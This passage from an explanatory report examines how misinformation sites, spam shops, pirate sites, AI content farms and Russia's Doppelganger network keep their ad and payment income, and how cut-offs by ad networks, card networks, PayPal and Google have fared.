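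A site that only copies another publisher's account number gains less, because any money from ads sold under that number goes to the account's owner. The copied number may still help the site look respectable to other ad companies.

In February 2022, Vekaria and colleagues collected ads.txt files from 669 misinformation sites and about 20,000 of the 100,000 most popular websites. They found about 79,000 seller accounts listed by more than one site. About 8,700 of these accounts (11%) appeared in the file of at least one misinformation site. Those accounts were shared by 412 sites on average, compared with 20 for the rest, and 85% of them were shared by sites with different owners, compared with 41% of the rest.

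The last two differences could arise even if misinformation sites joined accounts at random, because an account with hundreds of sites is more likely than an account with three to include a misinformation site and to include sites with different owners. Vekaria and colleagues instead take these differences as a sign that misinformation sites use large mixed accounts to hide. The 8,700 also includes accounts that a site listed but never used.

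Their second count is smaller but more reliable. They opened each of the 669 misinformation sites twice in a browser and searched the data passing between the site and the ad companies for known account numbers. They found misinformation sites using 297 shared accounts on 38 exchanges. At least 203 of these accounts included sites with different owners. The true number is probably higher, because a browser usually sees only the winning bid in each auction and some companies disguise the account numbers.

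Large ad companies had issued many of these accounts. Google had issued 120, which 127 misinformation sites used, and the exchange PubMatic had issued 48, which 67 used. Google runs an official programme that lets approved partners manage other publishers' ads through one account. Vekaria and colleagues linked 15 of the mixed accounts to this programme and found that 27 misinformation sites sold ads through its partners. The researchers could not tell whether Google or the partners were supposed to check those sites. One PubMatic account served 47 misinformation sites, although PubMatic's sellers.json file did not list it.

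All News Pipeline, the site that complained in 2018 that ads no longer covered its costs, was selling ad space through a PubMatic account it shared with eight other sites. Media Bias/Fact Check rated all nine as conspiracy or propaganda sites. PubMatic's publisher rules barred the kind of stories that Vekaria and colleagues found on the sites.

Dark pools seem to help misinformation sites get ads from well-known brands. More than half of the sites in a pool carried such ads, compared with less than a third of those outside one. But the sites in pools may also have had more readers, which would attract these brands anyway. Vekaria and colleagues wrote to 55 of the brands, and 11 replied. Eight confirmed that they had not known about the ads. Four said they had paid for, or switched on, a service that should have kept their ads off such sites.

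These figures show that misinformation sites use dark pools, but not how many started using them after being cut off. Vekaria and colleagues did not know which sites exchanges had refused. Papadogiannakis and colleagues counted only direct accounts, so a site that moved from its own Google account to a partner's shared one could appear in their results as dropped by Google. Some of the 51% fall at Google may therefore come from sites that switched accounts but still sold ad space through Google.

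### Warning the companies involved

Vekaria, Nithyanand and Shafiq (2024), in *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain*, tested whether emailing the companies involved would break up dark pools. They began with about 1,000 problem sites that carried ads, mostly misinformation sites but also pirate and phishing sites. They then used public files to identify 26,100 likely dark pools across 962 ad networks.

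Over nine months they worked through three groups in turn: 1,700 popular publishers whose account numbers also appeared in the problem sites' files, 644 ad networks, and 635 advertisers whose ads had appeared on the problem sites. They divided each group at random into three. One third received emails from the university researchers, and another third received emails branded as coming from Check My Ads, a campaign group that publicly criticises ad companies. The rest were not contacted until the study was over. Each email came with a report that gave up to 25 examples and suggested how to fix them.

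Vekaria and colleagues repeated their measurements four to five weeks after each round. They matched each company they had emailed with a similar one they had not, and compared the changes using difference-in-differences. A negative effect means the problem shrank more, or grew less, at the emailed companies than at their matches.

| Recipient | Outcome | Did better than their match | Average effect |
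|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Problem sites that list the publisher's account | 54.0% | +2.9 |
| Ad networks | Dark pools in accounts the network issued | 81.6% | −0.7 |
| Ad networks | Dark pools in accounts it holds at other networks | 76.9% | +3.2 |
| Advertisers | Dark pools at the network that placed the ad | 72.6% | +0.7 |

Vekaria and colleagues emphasise the percentages and conclude that emails work, especially when sent to ad networks. But they count a company as having acted if it did better than its match by any amount, and roughly half the companies would have done so by chance even if nobody had read the emails. The 54% for publishers is therefore very weak evidence that the emails worked, while the 81.6% for ad networks is much more convincing.

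The averages are less encouraging. The average fell only for accounts that ad networks had issued themselves, and by less than one account per network. This is a small improvement, since the first scan had found about 27 dark pools per network. In the other three rows, the companies that received emails did worse on average than their matches, because increases at a minority of companies outweighed decreases at the majority. The 54% of publishers that did better had about 30 fewer problem sites each, relative to their matches, which implies that the rest had about 40 more.

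Even the fall of 0.7 is slightly doubtful. Vekaria and colleagues report a rise of 0.8 after the academic emails and a fall of 0.6 after those from Check My Ads, which cannot average to a fall of 0.7. A missing minus sign before the 0.8 would explain the discrepancy. They also give no margins of error for the results by recipient. Twice as many companies received emails as did not, so each company in the control group was matched with two emailed companies on average, and one unusual company could distort several comparisons.

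The order of the emails makes it hard to say which recipients matter most. Advertisers were emailed last, when the easiest dark pools to eliminate may already have gone. Publishers may have complained to their ad networks before the networks received their emails. A network that received an email could also have contacted others in the control group, which would make the emails look less effective than they were.

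The replies help to explain why the networks did better. Recipients opened about four-fifths of the emails, but only 68 sent more than a standard acknowledgement. Several publishers wanted to help but did not know how. One had added whatever lines its ad exchange told it to add. A publisher can clean up its own file but cannot stop another site from listing the same account number, whereas an ad network can close the account or issue a new number. One network insisted that the report about it was wrong, then within hours noted in its sellers.json file that it no longer worked with the misinformation publisher.

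Nobody measured what the problem sites earned before and after the emails. A site that loses one shared account can look for another, and a month is too short to show how many did. Vekaria and colleagues suggest the trade body behind the two files could send such warnings automatically, since it already collects the files every day and there are far fewer ad networks than publishers. The networks would still have to act against their own interests, because they earn a share of every ad they sell, and most have never signed the code.

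## Payment and advertising cut-offs against spam sellers and pirate sites

Researchers have measured cut-offs more closely for shops that advertise by spam email and websites that offer pirated films, music and software than for fake-news sites. Complaints to card networks nearly ended online card sales of counterfeit software in late 2011, but a European agreement to keep ads off pirate sites had no measurable effect on the average ad company.

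### Following spam from the email to the bank

Rao and Reiley (2012), in *The Economics of Spam*, estimated that spammers and the shops they advertise took in about $200 million a year worldwide, slightly less than the Global Disinformation Index's estimate for disinformation sites. In their conclusion, quoted in *All the Spammers in the World May Only Make $200 Million*, they put the price of sending spam at $20 to $50 per million emails.

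But very few recipients buy anything. A blog post by Schneier, also called *The Economics of Spam*, reports that researchers who infiltrated the Storm botnet, a network of hijacked computers, counted 28 sales from almost 350 million emails. The sales came to $2,731.88, or less than $8 per million emails. Sending the emails at $20 per million would have lost money, so whoever sent them presumably paid less. Rao and Reiley argued that with margins this thin, even a modest rise in the shops' costs could make many campaigns unprofitable, and they recommended acting against payment processing.

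Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011), in *Click Trajectories*, tried to find out which of the services behind spam would be hardest to replace. From August to October 2010 they collected nearly a billion links from spam emails, supplied by anti-spam companies and by botnet software they ran themselves. Their program opened enough links to cover the domains behind 98% of the total, then grouped the pages by similarity. They kept only shops selling medicines, imitation luxury goods or counterfeit software. These shops used 69,002 domains but belonged to 45 affiliate programmes. A programme supplies the shop's pages, takes the payments, arranges delivery and pays the spammer a commission, typically 30% to 50% of each sale.

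The researchers then placed orders with the main programmes, using a new prepaid Visa card each time. They attempted 120 purchases, of which 76 were authorised, and the card issuer's records showed which bank had acted for the seller. One email advertised a shop called Pharmacy Express. The shop's domain came from a Russian registrar, and its pages were served from a computer in Brazil and its checkout from one in Turkey. A bank in Azerbaijan took the money, and the pills arrived from India ten days later.

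Only about a dozen banks handled all 76 purchases, and three of them served the programmes behind more than 95% of the spam. Registrars were fairly concentrated too, and one Russian company had registered almost 40% of the advertised domains. But a seller could buy a new domain for under $1 and rent a new host for as little as $30 a month. Opening a merchant account, which a shop needs to accept cards, usually took days or weeks, and Levchenko and colleagues found no intermediary that would provide one in less than five days. They kept placing orders for four months after the study, and only one new bank appeared.

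The 95% figure measures the volume of spam, not sales. It also assumes that each programme used the same banks for all its shops, as the test purchases suggested. The study shows only where sellers looked vulnerable, because nobody had yet tried a systematic cut-off. Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American card issuers refuse certain payments to the few banks on a regularly updated blacklist.

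### Complaints against the sellers' bank accounts

Owners of drug and software brands complained to the card networks instead. The networks' contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country (Krebs on Security, 2012). A brand owner makes a test purchase and sends the evidence to Visa, which identifies the seller's bank and warns it of possible fines. The bank then investigates. Visa toughened its rules and raised its fines in 2011.

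Banks that accept risky merchants commonly hold back 10% of their revenue for three to six months to cover refunds and fines. If a bank closes a merchant's account, it may keep this money, which can exceed $1 million for a large programme.

McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the effects of the complaints. Over two years they completed 429 test purchases from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 software programmes, which together used 30 banks. They also learned the dates and targets of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the account disappeared within 30 days of the complaint.

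McCoy and colleagues then checked what happened to their next purchase from the same programme. The table compares accounts that closed after a complaint with accounts that closed with no known complaint.

| Closed accounts | Number | Next purchase used the same bank | Used another bank | No later purchase succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacies, no complaint | 141 | 35% | 47% | 18% |
| Pharmacies, complaint | 32 | 9% | 78% | 13% |
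| Software, no complaint | 44 | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| Software, complaint | 16 | 13% | 50% | 38% |

Complaints clearly caused sellers to lose their banks, but most found another. Pharmacy programmes that had drawn a complaint were no more likely than the rest to stop taking payments. The software sellers did worse, though with only 16 accounts the difference could be due to chance. Some purchases may also have failed only because the seller recognised the researchers.

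The sellers' own messages are better evidence that the software trade collapsed. One large software company had complained about every programme and pursued each new account as it opened. In late November 2011 a programme called OEMPay told its affiliates that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A participant on a Russian-language forum soon reported that all the software programmes had closed.

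This was a slight exaggeration. Some programmes kept trying, and one ran its payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Two others kept their banks when they stopped selling the complaining company's products, because only a brand's owner can complain about its misuse. The campaign also had some luck, because the software sellers relied on just four banks before it began, and one of these ran into an unrelated banking crisis that same month.

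### How the pharmacies adapted

McCoy and colleagues describe in detail how one seller replaced its banks, though they did not systematically measure how long sellers took to do so. In mid-November 2011 brand owners complained about both bank accounts of PharmCash, a pharmacy programme. The accounts were gone within two months, which was unusually slow, and PharmCash soon had new ones at the same two banks. After a second round of complaints it moved to two Chinese banks, having replaced its accounts twice in well under a year.

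However, staying in business became more expensive. Some pharmacies telephoned new customers to check that they were genuine, and others demanded a scan of a driving licence or a prescription. An affiliate of one programme that required photo identification complained that only about 10% of his orders now went through. Many programmes also disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. In 2010 nearly 90% of pharmacy payments carried the correct category code, but by mid-2012 only about 30% did. Banks close miscoded accounts quickly when they notice them, and a person does not need to own a brand to complain about one.

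Specialist payment companies later took over spotting investigators. USENIX's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, a summary of a talk by McCoy, describes systems that try to block test purchases while letting real customers pay. A brand owner who wants to keep getting sellers' accounts closed therefore needs a steady supply of new names, cards and addresses for test purchases.

### A smaller trade that depended on PayPal

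A fake-news operator like Boris in Veles was closer in scale to "booters", which sell denial-of-service attacks by subscription, than to a pharmacy programme that could afford to lose $1 million. One booter earned about $2,000 a month. Few could pay the $25,000 to $50,000 that a merchant account for such a risky business cost, and most relied on PayPal.

Karami, Park and McCoy (2015), in *Stress Testing the Booters*, monitored the PayPal accounts of 23 booters, which sell denial-of-service attacks, for about six weeks in 2014. They then began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which froze them along with any money in them. The average lifespan of an account fell from about eight days to about three, and the share of booters able to take PayPal on a given day fell from 70–80% to 10–30%. Seven booters closed, and most of the others turned to alternatives such as Bitcoin.

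Bitcoin seems to have been a poor substitute for PayPal. Fewer than 2% of registered users paid at a booter that accepted only Bitcoin, compared with 15% and 23% at two that took PayPal, although press coverage had probably brought the Bitcoin-only booter many curious visitors. The study had no comparison group, and some of the seven might have closed anyway. The pressure also depended on constant monitoring, because some booters began to hide their web addresses from PayPal and others gave payment details only to customers who wrote in.

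### Europe's agreement on pirate sites

Pirate sites, like most fake-news sites, get most of their income from advertising. In October 2016, after talks organised by the European Commission, advertisers and ad companies agreed on principles for keeping ads off sites that infringe copyright. The principles contained no sanctions, and the Commission did not publish the names of those who had accepted them. A fuller agreement, with publicly named signatories, followed in June 2018.

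Batikas, Claussen and Peukert (2019), in *Follow the Money*, tested whether ad companies then left the pirate sites. When a page loads an ad, a video player or a comment box from another company, it sends a request to that company's server. Batikas and colleagues used a public archive of such requests, recorded about twice a month, to see which outside services 392 pirate sites used. The data covered 43 ad services based in the EU and 487 based elsewhere. The comparison group was 6,659 services outside advertising, which the agreement did not cover. They counted the pirate sites using each service and compared the changes using difference-in-differences.

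In the year after the first agreement, the number of pirate sites using the average EU ad service fell by about 4% relative to the comparison group, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. The most widely used EU services lost 42% of their pirate sites. They did not lose ordinary websites in the same way, which suggests that they were avoiding piracy. But this group included only about six companies, with a small combined share of the market. Ad services outside the EU showed no significant change.

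The estimate also varies with the period. When Batikas and colleagues gave more weight to widely used services, the fall among EU services was 17.5% over a year but only about 8% over the first six months, which was not statistically significant. They could not isolate the effect of the 2018 agreement, because the EU's data protection law had come into force a month earlier and ad services were also losing ordinary websites.

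Visits to the pirate sites did not fall. Page views at sites that had used an EU ad service rose by about 9% over the year relative to sites that had not. The margin of error includes zero, but a fall of more than about 6% is unlikely. Nobody knows whether the sites earned less. Even if they did, they might have kept their visitors, because a site that offers other people's films can keep attracting people with very little money, as the Veles sites could with copied articles.

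Batikas and colleagues saw a parallel with fake news. When Google announced its rule in November 2016, two smaller ad companies, PubMatic and OpenX, said they would not change their policies. One said it did not make it its business "to police editorial content". PubMatic later adopted new rules, but they did not keep misinformation sites out.

### Would the same methods work against false news?

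The software company succeeded because few banks would accept the sellers, a new account was slow and expensive to get, the goods were plainly illegal, and the company kept testing and complaining. The pharmacies also broke the law and depended on equally few banks, but the complaints against them were less thorough, and most of these pharmacies survived. Pirate sites broke the law too, but they could choose from hundreds of ad companies, and the agreement relied on each company to police itself.

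Most misinformation sites rely on ads rather than card payments for revenue, and they can get ads from many suppliers. The ten largest reputable ad servers together supplied only two-thirds of the advertising on fake-news sites. Card payments, by contrast, pass through very few companies. Three banks handled the payments for nearly all the spam, and one large online pharmacy studied by McCoy received over 95% of its revenue through cards.

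Replacing an ad network also costs less than replacing a bank. The nearest equivalent to the money banks hold back is advertising income a network has not yet paid out, which some Veles operators reportedly lost.

The biggest difference is that most false news is lawful, so the card networks' ban on illegal goods does not apply to it. Exceptions include the fake version of ABC News, whose owner was using another company's brand. Payment companies can also drop lawful customers. *Safer Digital Intimacy For Sex Workers And Beyond* (2024) reports that payment apps cut off sex workers even when their work is legal, although US law does not require it. But when a cut-off rests only on a company's own policy, the company can change the policy, and a competitor is free to take the customer.

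No one has much to gain by complaining about false news, either. A software company may win back sales when a counterfeiter closes, so it has reason to pay people to make test purchases. An advertiser that finds its ad on a fake-news site can exclude the site from its own campaigns, but the site can still sell the space to others. Campaign groups such as Check My Ads complain on the public's behalf, and their evidence is easier to collect than evidence from test purchases because anyone can open a page and see whose ads it carries.

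Card networks have their own reason to look for fraud, because it harms their cardholders and banks. Visa reports that in about a year its scam unit, working with banks and police, helped dismantle more than 25,000 fraudulent merchants. Ad networks, by contrast, profit from the fake-news sites they serve. The methods used against spam shops should therefore work best when a false story leads to an illegal sale. For example, if an article about a miracle cure sends readers to a shop that takes cards for an unapproved medicine, the shop is open to the same complaints as a spam pharmacy.

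## AI content farms and the advertising that pays for them

An AI content farm is a site or group of sites that publishes mostly AI-generated articles with little human editing. Most earn their money from automated advertising, as the fake-news sites of 2016 did. But the clearest cut-offs of 2026 came from Google's search and news services, not from ad networks. Brown Brothers Media, the best-documented farm, stopped publishing in September 2026, at about the time its sites vanished from Google News. It is unclear whether the sites also lost their ads.

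### How a farm works

An old web address with a good reputation is worth more to an operator than a new one because it already ranks well in searches. The British company Clickout Media bought news sites and used their standing with Google to promote online casinos, as Ponsford reported in *Press Gazette exposé of parasite SEO firm removed from Google results* (2026). In some cases journalists lost their jobs to AI writers. Other operators set up new sites in bulk. DoubleVerify, which checks online ads for fraud, found a single group running a network of more than 200 such sites, which it called AutoBait, according to Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026).

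The AutoBait operators had left the instructions for their AI model visible in the sites' code, including a request for pictures that looked like smartphone photos. DoubleVerify estimated that a whole article could cost less than $2.25 to generate, Mediaweek reported. Other farms rewrite what journalists have published. Jordaan (2026) reports in *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* that Jean-Marc Manach, a French journalist who tracks such sites, found articles translated from outlets such as Politico and Euronews, and AI paraphrases of other reporters' work.

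Many of the content farms' readers come from Google Discover, which recommends articles to phone users, and from AI search, which answers questions and cites web pages. Operators who tailored their pages to search engines now also tailor them to chatbots, a practice that marketers call generative engine optimisation.

Once a reader arrives, the page shows as many ads as possible. Some AutoBait articles had dozens of slides and several ads that changed every few seconds, so one article could create hundreds of chances to show an ad.

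In July 2026 the ANA, Fiducia and the Trustworthy Accountability Group, an industry body, found that "AI slop", meaning cheap, mass-produced AI content, was passing the checks advertisers use to avoid junk. Some advertisers were paying more to appear beside it than on legitimate sites (Adweek, *AI Slop Is Fooling Advertisers' Verification Tools*, 2026). The checks mostly measure whether a real person could see the ad, which is a poor guide to the article's quality (EMARKETER, *AI slop exposes a blind spot in programmatic advertising*). A slideshow that keeps people clicking can score well. The ads.txt and sellers.json files don't help either, because they don't show whether a site is the local newspaper it appears to be (Rijo, *Explaining pink slime*, 2026).

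### How many farms there are

Counts of AI content farms range from about 3,000 to more than 220,000, mainly because the companies counting them define a farm differently. NewsGuard (2026) counts sites that it has assessed with its own analysts and an AI detector from Pangram Labs. Deepsee.io, which keeps a list of sites for advertisers to avoid, gave Digiday its much larger figure for the article *AI ‘girlfriend ads’ are fueling a new wave of MFA sites*. *AI slop websites rise fivefold with GEO optimization* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026) reports data from DoubleVerify, which measures advertising as well as sites.

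| Counter | What it counts | Latest figure | Earlier figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard | News and information sites written largely by AI | More than 3,000 (March 2026) | About half as many a year before |
| Manach | AI-generated news sites in French | More than 15,000 (July 2026) | – |
| Deepsee.io | Domains it classes as AI slop | 221,194 (2026) | 96,791 (2025) |
| DoubleVerify | Monthly ad requests from AI slop pages | 834 million (September 2026) | 184 million (January 2026) |

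NewsGuard has the strictest definition, which requires a site to meet four criteria, beginning with clear evidence that AI produced a substantial part of its content (NewsGuard). An earlier version also required that the site lack adequate human oversight, hide its use of AI and appear to an ordinary reader to be written by people (The Decoder).

The Decoder reported that by March 2026 the list was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. It had doubled to 3,000 in a year, an average of only about 125 a month, so either operators had started opening sites much faster or the new detector was finding more of them. If the list has kept growing by 300 to 500 a month, it would have between 5,700 and 7,500 sites by December 2026.

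Manach has found about five times as many sites in French alone as NewsGuard had found in all the languages it covers, so NewsGuard's list probably misses most farms. Fewer than 300 operators run most of Manach's sites, an average of more than 25 each. A provider that works through a list of addresses will always be behind, but one that identifies the operator can drop dozens of sites at once.

DoubleVerify found more than five times as many slop sites in the second quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, but only four times as much traffic, so the average site had less traffic. Ad requests can also outnumber both page views and paid ads, because one page can send many requests and the exchange may not find a buyer for all of them. If every request in September had produced an ad at $3.48 per thousand, the average that large advertisers paid in late 2025, the total would have been about $2.9 million.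 That price is probably too high for slop, but DoubleVerify presumably sees only part of the market. NewsGuard, Deepsee.io and DoubleVerify all sell ways of avoiding these sites, so they benefit when the problem looks large.

### Filler and political falsehoods

None of these figures measures how many sites publish false political stories. Much of what AI content farms produce is harmless filler. On 2 September 2026 Silicon Canals, a technology title owned by Brown Brothers Media, published *Psychology says people who avoid eye contact in conversation aren't necessarily aloof* (2026). The article may well be accurate, but its purpose was to attract clicks, and a farm can earn as much from true filler as from false stories.

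Some farms spread false stories. The Decoder, reporting on NewsGuard's earlier findings, mentions false claims about politicians, old events presented as new and invented celebrity deaths. Like the operators in Veles, such farms could switch to other subjects if political stories stopped making money.

Partisan "pink slime" sites, by contrast, exist to persuade readers. They imitate local newspapers and usually don't disclose who pays for them. Their operators generate most articles automatically from public records and add a few political ones. NewsGuard counted 1,265 such outlets in the United States in June 2024, more than the 1,213 daily newspapers still operating. Rijo explains that they rarely rely on search for readers. Four of these operations spent about $3.94 million on Facebook and Instagram ads before the 2022 midterm elections. Removing a site from search results or cutting it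 off from an ad network would do little to an operator who uses a sponsor's money to advertise for readers.

### Google's rules on mass-produced content

Google's ad policies, which are separate from its rules for search results, prohibit sites from earning money from spammy, automatically generated content. Google enforced these policies poorly in the early days of AI content farms. In June 2023 NewsGuard found 393 ads from well-known brands on unreliable AI-generated news sites, and Google had served 356 of them (91%). These figures are too old to show whether enforcement has since improved.

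The main rule for search is Google's policy on "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings. It applies whether people, AI or both wrote the pages (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Scaled Content Abuse*). Google had long taken a similar view of authorship. When reporters found AI copies of other outlets' stories in Google News, the company replied that it did not focus on whether a person or a machine had written an article (404 Media, *Google News Is Boosting Garbage AI-Generated Articles*). By June 2026 Google's spam policies also covered attempts to manipulate the AI answers in its search results (Southern, 2026, *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard*).

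The rule against scaled content abuse does not depend on whether the pages are true. A farm with 10,000 accurate articles about eye contact can break it, and someone who carefully writes one false story a week does not.

One of the two ways Google enforces its search rules is the spam update, which changes its automated systems and affects many sites at once. *The August 2026 Google Spam Update* (Gabe, 2026) reports that the update took just over two days to roll out and caused very large drops for some sites. Gabe, a consultant whom several affected companies had contacted, found that sites could disappear from Google's AI answers as well as its ordinary results. ChatGPT sometimes draws on Google too, so a site can also lose readers there.

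The other method is a manual action, a penalty that a human reviewer at Google imposes on a particular site. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Is Google Issuing More Google Search Manual Action Penalties?* that search specialists noticed more of these in September and early October 2026, though this is their impression, not a count.

A site can recover from either penalty, but Gabe says that this usually takes months, during which the owner has to remove the spam and stop producing more. John Mueller of Google has warned that the company's systems may continue to rate a site by its old low-value pages (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Old Low-Value Pages May Affect Site Recovery*). This means an expensive clean-up for an ordinary business with some bad pages, while an AI content farm would have to delete most of its pages.

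### Brown Brothers Media

Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, run Brown Brothers Media. They set up in Vietnam, where living and labour were cheap, and at first hired freelancers in South-East Asia to write large numbers of articles, according to A.V. Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*. Former insiders told Futurism that by September 2024 the company had dismissed a large share of its writers and turned to AI (Dupré and Christian, 2026, *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire*).

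The company bought titles that had built up a readership, such as Silicon Canals, Space Daily and VegOut, a magazine about plant-based food. VegOut's founder, who sold it after running it for about ten years, complained that the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website". In *Our Publications*, Brown Brothers Media lists 13 titles and "25+" editors and writers, and promises that named experts write every article. Dupré and Christian counted many thousands of articles a month and found plagiarism, fabricated information and authors who did not exist. Even at 5,000 articles a month, 25 people would have had to write 200 each.

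In 2025 the company claimed more than 50 million page views a month. The A.V. Club, summarising the investigation, said the company had more traffic than the American broadcaster NPR and nearly as much as The Washington Post. Outsiders cannot easily check these figures. With four ads on each page, 50 million views would produce 200 million ad requests a month, more than DoubleVerify recorded from all AI slop pages in January 2026. The company may have exaggerated its traffic, or DoubleVerify may not have recognised its titles as slop.

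Its advertising income is not public. Fifty million views would bring in $35,000 a month at the Global Disinformation Index's assumed rate of $0.70 per thousand views, and $140,000 at $2.80, the highest rate the index mentions. These sums have to cover buying the titles as well as running them.

Most of the readers seemed to come from Google, and the company's articles often filled the top of the "For You" page in Google News. Their headlines were very long and emotional, and sometimes several versions of the same story appeared. The August spam update evidently did not stop the company. On 3 September one of its publications ran *Google's spam update isn't broadly targeting AI content* (2026), which argued that sites with an established readership were surviving the update, while publishers of 400 formulaic articles a week were not.

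Dupré and Christian published their investigation on 17 September. The company had already begun deleting large amounts of content when they asked it questions. Google had offered only a generic comment and did not seem to have taken lasting action. On 30 September, the same reporters' *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (2026) reported that the company had stopped publishing, at least for now. *Σκάνδαλο στην αμερικανική δημοσιογραφία με εταιρεία που αγόραζε site* (2026), Madata.GR's Greek summary of the reporting, says that the company's sites had disappeared from Google News about two weeks after the investigation appeared, and that even a search for a site's exact name brought up only its social media accounts, other sites' mentions of it or unrelated businesses.

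### Did ads or search matter more?

Google could probably have cut off some of the company's ad income easily. In early September, pages on Silicon Canals and Direct Message News had the same AdSense account number in their code, and the company says it manages its titles' "monetisation strategy" centrally (Brown Brothers Media). Closing the account would have affected at least those two titles, though this was not a dark pool, because they had the same owner. The code doesn't show how many of their ads came through AdSense, and there is no clear evidence that Google closed the account.

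Losing its place in Google probably hurt the company more than losing AdSense. It could have sold the same page views through another ad network, perhaps at a lower price, but without readers it had nothing to sell. The larger publishers in Veles were in much the same position when they lost their Facebook pages.

This comparison is based on how the business worked, not on measurements of its income. The company may have stopped publishing because its sites disappeared from Google, because of the bad publicity, or to clean up its sites and ask Google to restore them. It is also unclear from the reports whether the company stopped before or after the sites disappeared.

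The sites had not returned to Google News by early October 2026, and there is no good evidence about what has happened to them since. Starting again under new names would be harder for this company than for the AutoBait group, because it paid for old titles and their reputations, which a new address would lack. But the brothers still have the software and experience to fill another set of sites.

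### Other farms that lost their place in Google

National Today, a site with a section of supposedly local American news, had an even larger archive. Google had indexed more than 850,000 of the section's AI-generated pages, according to *An AI 'News' Site Published 850,000 Fake Local Stories. Then It Vanished* (Bernstein, 2026). Many were rewritten from real newspapers and carried the names of invented reporters. Futurism counted around 300 articles from a single day before losing track. Google imposed a manual action for scaled content abuse and removed the section from its index within days of Futurism's report.

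ChatGPT also stopped citing nearly all of the section's pages, which suggests that Google can reduce a farm's reach even on a competitor's service. This is one case, reported second-hand by Bernstein, who runs a marketing agency and relies on the work of Futurism and Gabe. Nobody seems to have reported how much the section earned or whether its owner moved the articles elsewhere.

Google acted quickly against Clickout Media too. Press Gazette published its investigation on 25 March 2026, and by 30 March some of the company's sites were gone from Google's results. An ad-network ban would probably have done little, because the company used the sites to promote casinos. But fast removals can also hurt journalists. Google removed Press Gazette's investigation from its index after someone filed a bogus copyright complaint.

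In all three cases, Google acted after reporters exposed the farm. This may not be how Google usually works, since sites it removes without press coverage rarely attract attention later. Still, its automated systems had let National Today reach 850,000 pages. In early November 2026, Google's index still held more than six million pages from Facebook Answers, a directory of AI-generated summaries of public Facebook posts, according to a count by Gabe that Bernstein cites. Those pages ranked for millions of searches. Meta's directory is not a fake news site, but its size suggests Google does not apply the rule to every large collection of AI pages.

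### Payouts for AI videos

A video maker can earn money without a website, a web host or an ad network account, because YouTube sells ads on the videos and pays approved creators a share. According to Adweek, the July 2026 industry report found that AI slop was growing fastest on social media.

Some of these videos contain political falsehoods. *AI “news” channels are flooding YouTube with blue-state doom* (Stan, August 2026) described channels that used AI to invent stories about economic collapse in states run by Democrats, such as companies fleeing California, shops running out of food and teachers quitting in large numbers. One channel falsely claimed that Walmart was closing hundreds of Californian stores. Some of the channels drew hundreds of thousands of views, though it is unclear how many of them YouTube paid.

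YouTube's payment rules resemble Google's search rules. Since July 2025, YouTube's "inauthentic content" policy has barred mass-produced and repetitive videos from earning money, whether or not the maker used AI. A channel that posts near-identical videos about collapsing states could lose its income without YouTube having to decide whether the stories were false.

The best-known cut-off of AI video makers came in March 2025, when YouTube stopped paying Screen Culture and KH Studio, two channels that made fake film trailers. It acted after an investigation by Deadline, a film industry publication. The channels regained their payouts by labelling their videos as parodies or "concept trailers", then dropped the labels. They kept making the videos until December 2025, when YouTube deleted both channels, which together had more than two million subscribers, according to Deadline.

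X, formerly Twitter, has a narrower rule on undisclosed AI content. In March 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced that creators who post AI-generated videos of armed conflict without labelling them would lose their share of the company's revenue for 90 days, and permanently if they did it again. The rule would not cover an unlabelled video about empty shops in California. A creator can also comply by adding a label, even if the events in the video never happened.

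The best figures on payouts cover unreliable accounts in general, not AI channels specifically. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* found that 81% of eligible low-credibility YouTube channels appeared to receive payouts, compared with 90% of high-credibility channels. On Facebook the gap was wider, at 22% for low-credibility accounts and about half for high-credibility ones. YouTube channels that Science Feedback rates as unreliable therefore seem to lose their payouts only slightly more often than reliable ones. The comparison may understate how often YouTube acts against unreliable channels, because it would not include those YouTube has already deleted.

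These figures are estimates based on public signs that an account earns money. Science Feedback asked the platforms for better data in January 2026 under researchers' right of access in the EU's Digital Services Act, but had received no reply when it published its results.

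## State-backed operations that use AI

An AI content farm needs readers to earn income, but a sponsored operator can continue without readers or the income they bring. Doppelganger, a Russian network of fake news sites, is the best-documented example. The US government seized 32 of its domains on 4 September 2024, and within a day the operators had registered replacements for at least 12 of them. Sanctions on a hosting company and closures of ChatGPT accounts have also failed to stop such operators for long. But most of this evidence covers how much the operators published or which companies served them, and very little covers how many people they reached or persuaded.

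### Doppelganger

Some Doppelganger sites imitate real newspapers, and others use invented names such as Reliable Recent News (RRN). The US Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of Seizure Warrant* (2024), by an FBI agent, names three Russian organisations that ran the network: Social Design Agency, Structura and ANO Dialog. They worked under the direction of the Russian Presidential Administration, in particular its first deputy chief of staff, Sergei Kiriyenko. The agent had copies of the Social Design Agency's project proposals and notes from its meetings with Kiriyenko. The affidavit only had to show probable cause and has not been tested at trial, but few influence operations have left such direct evidence of who was in charge.

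According to the affidavit, the operators used AI tools to make some of their social media ads. *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024), by DFRLab, a research group at the American think tank the Atlantic Council, found Spanish articles on RRN that closely resembled translations by DeepL. Neither source shows how much of the original text AI wrote.

The network published too little to need AI writers. By the end of September 2024 RRN had more than 31,000 article pages, but it published in at least nine languages and most stories appeared in most of them, so there were probably only a few thousand different stories. The other sites that DFRLab examined had between 1,080 and 1,242 articles each. Most had started in the spring or summer of 2023, so they had published two or three articles a day, which one person could write without AI. By comparison,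 Brown Brothers Media published many thousands of articles a month.

The number of sites depends on what is counted. The Justice Department seized 32 domains, and DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) covers 48, about 60% of which imitated real news outlets. In July 2024, Qurium found one hosting company serving hundreds of addresses in the network's outer layer.

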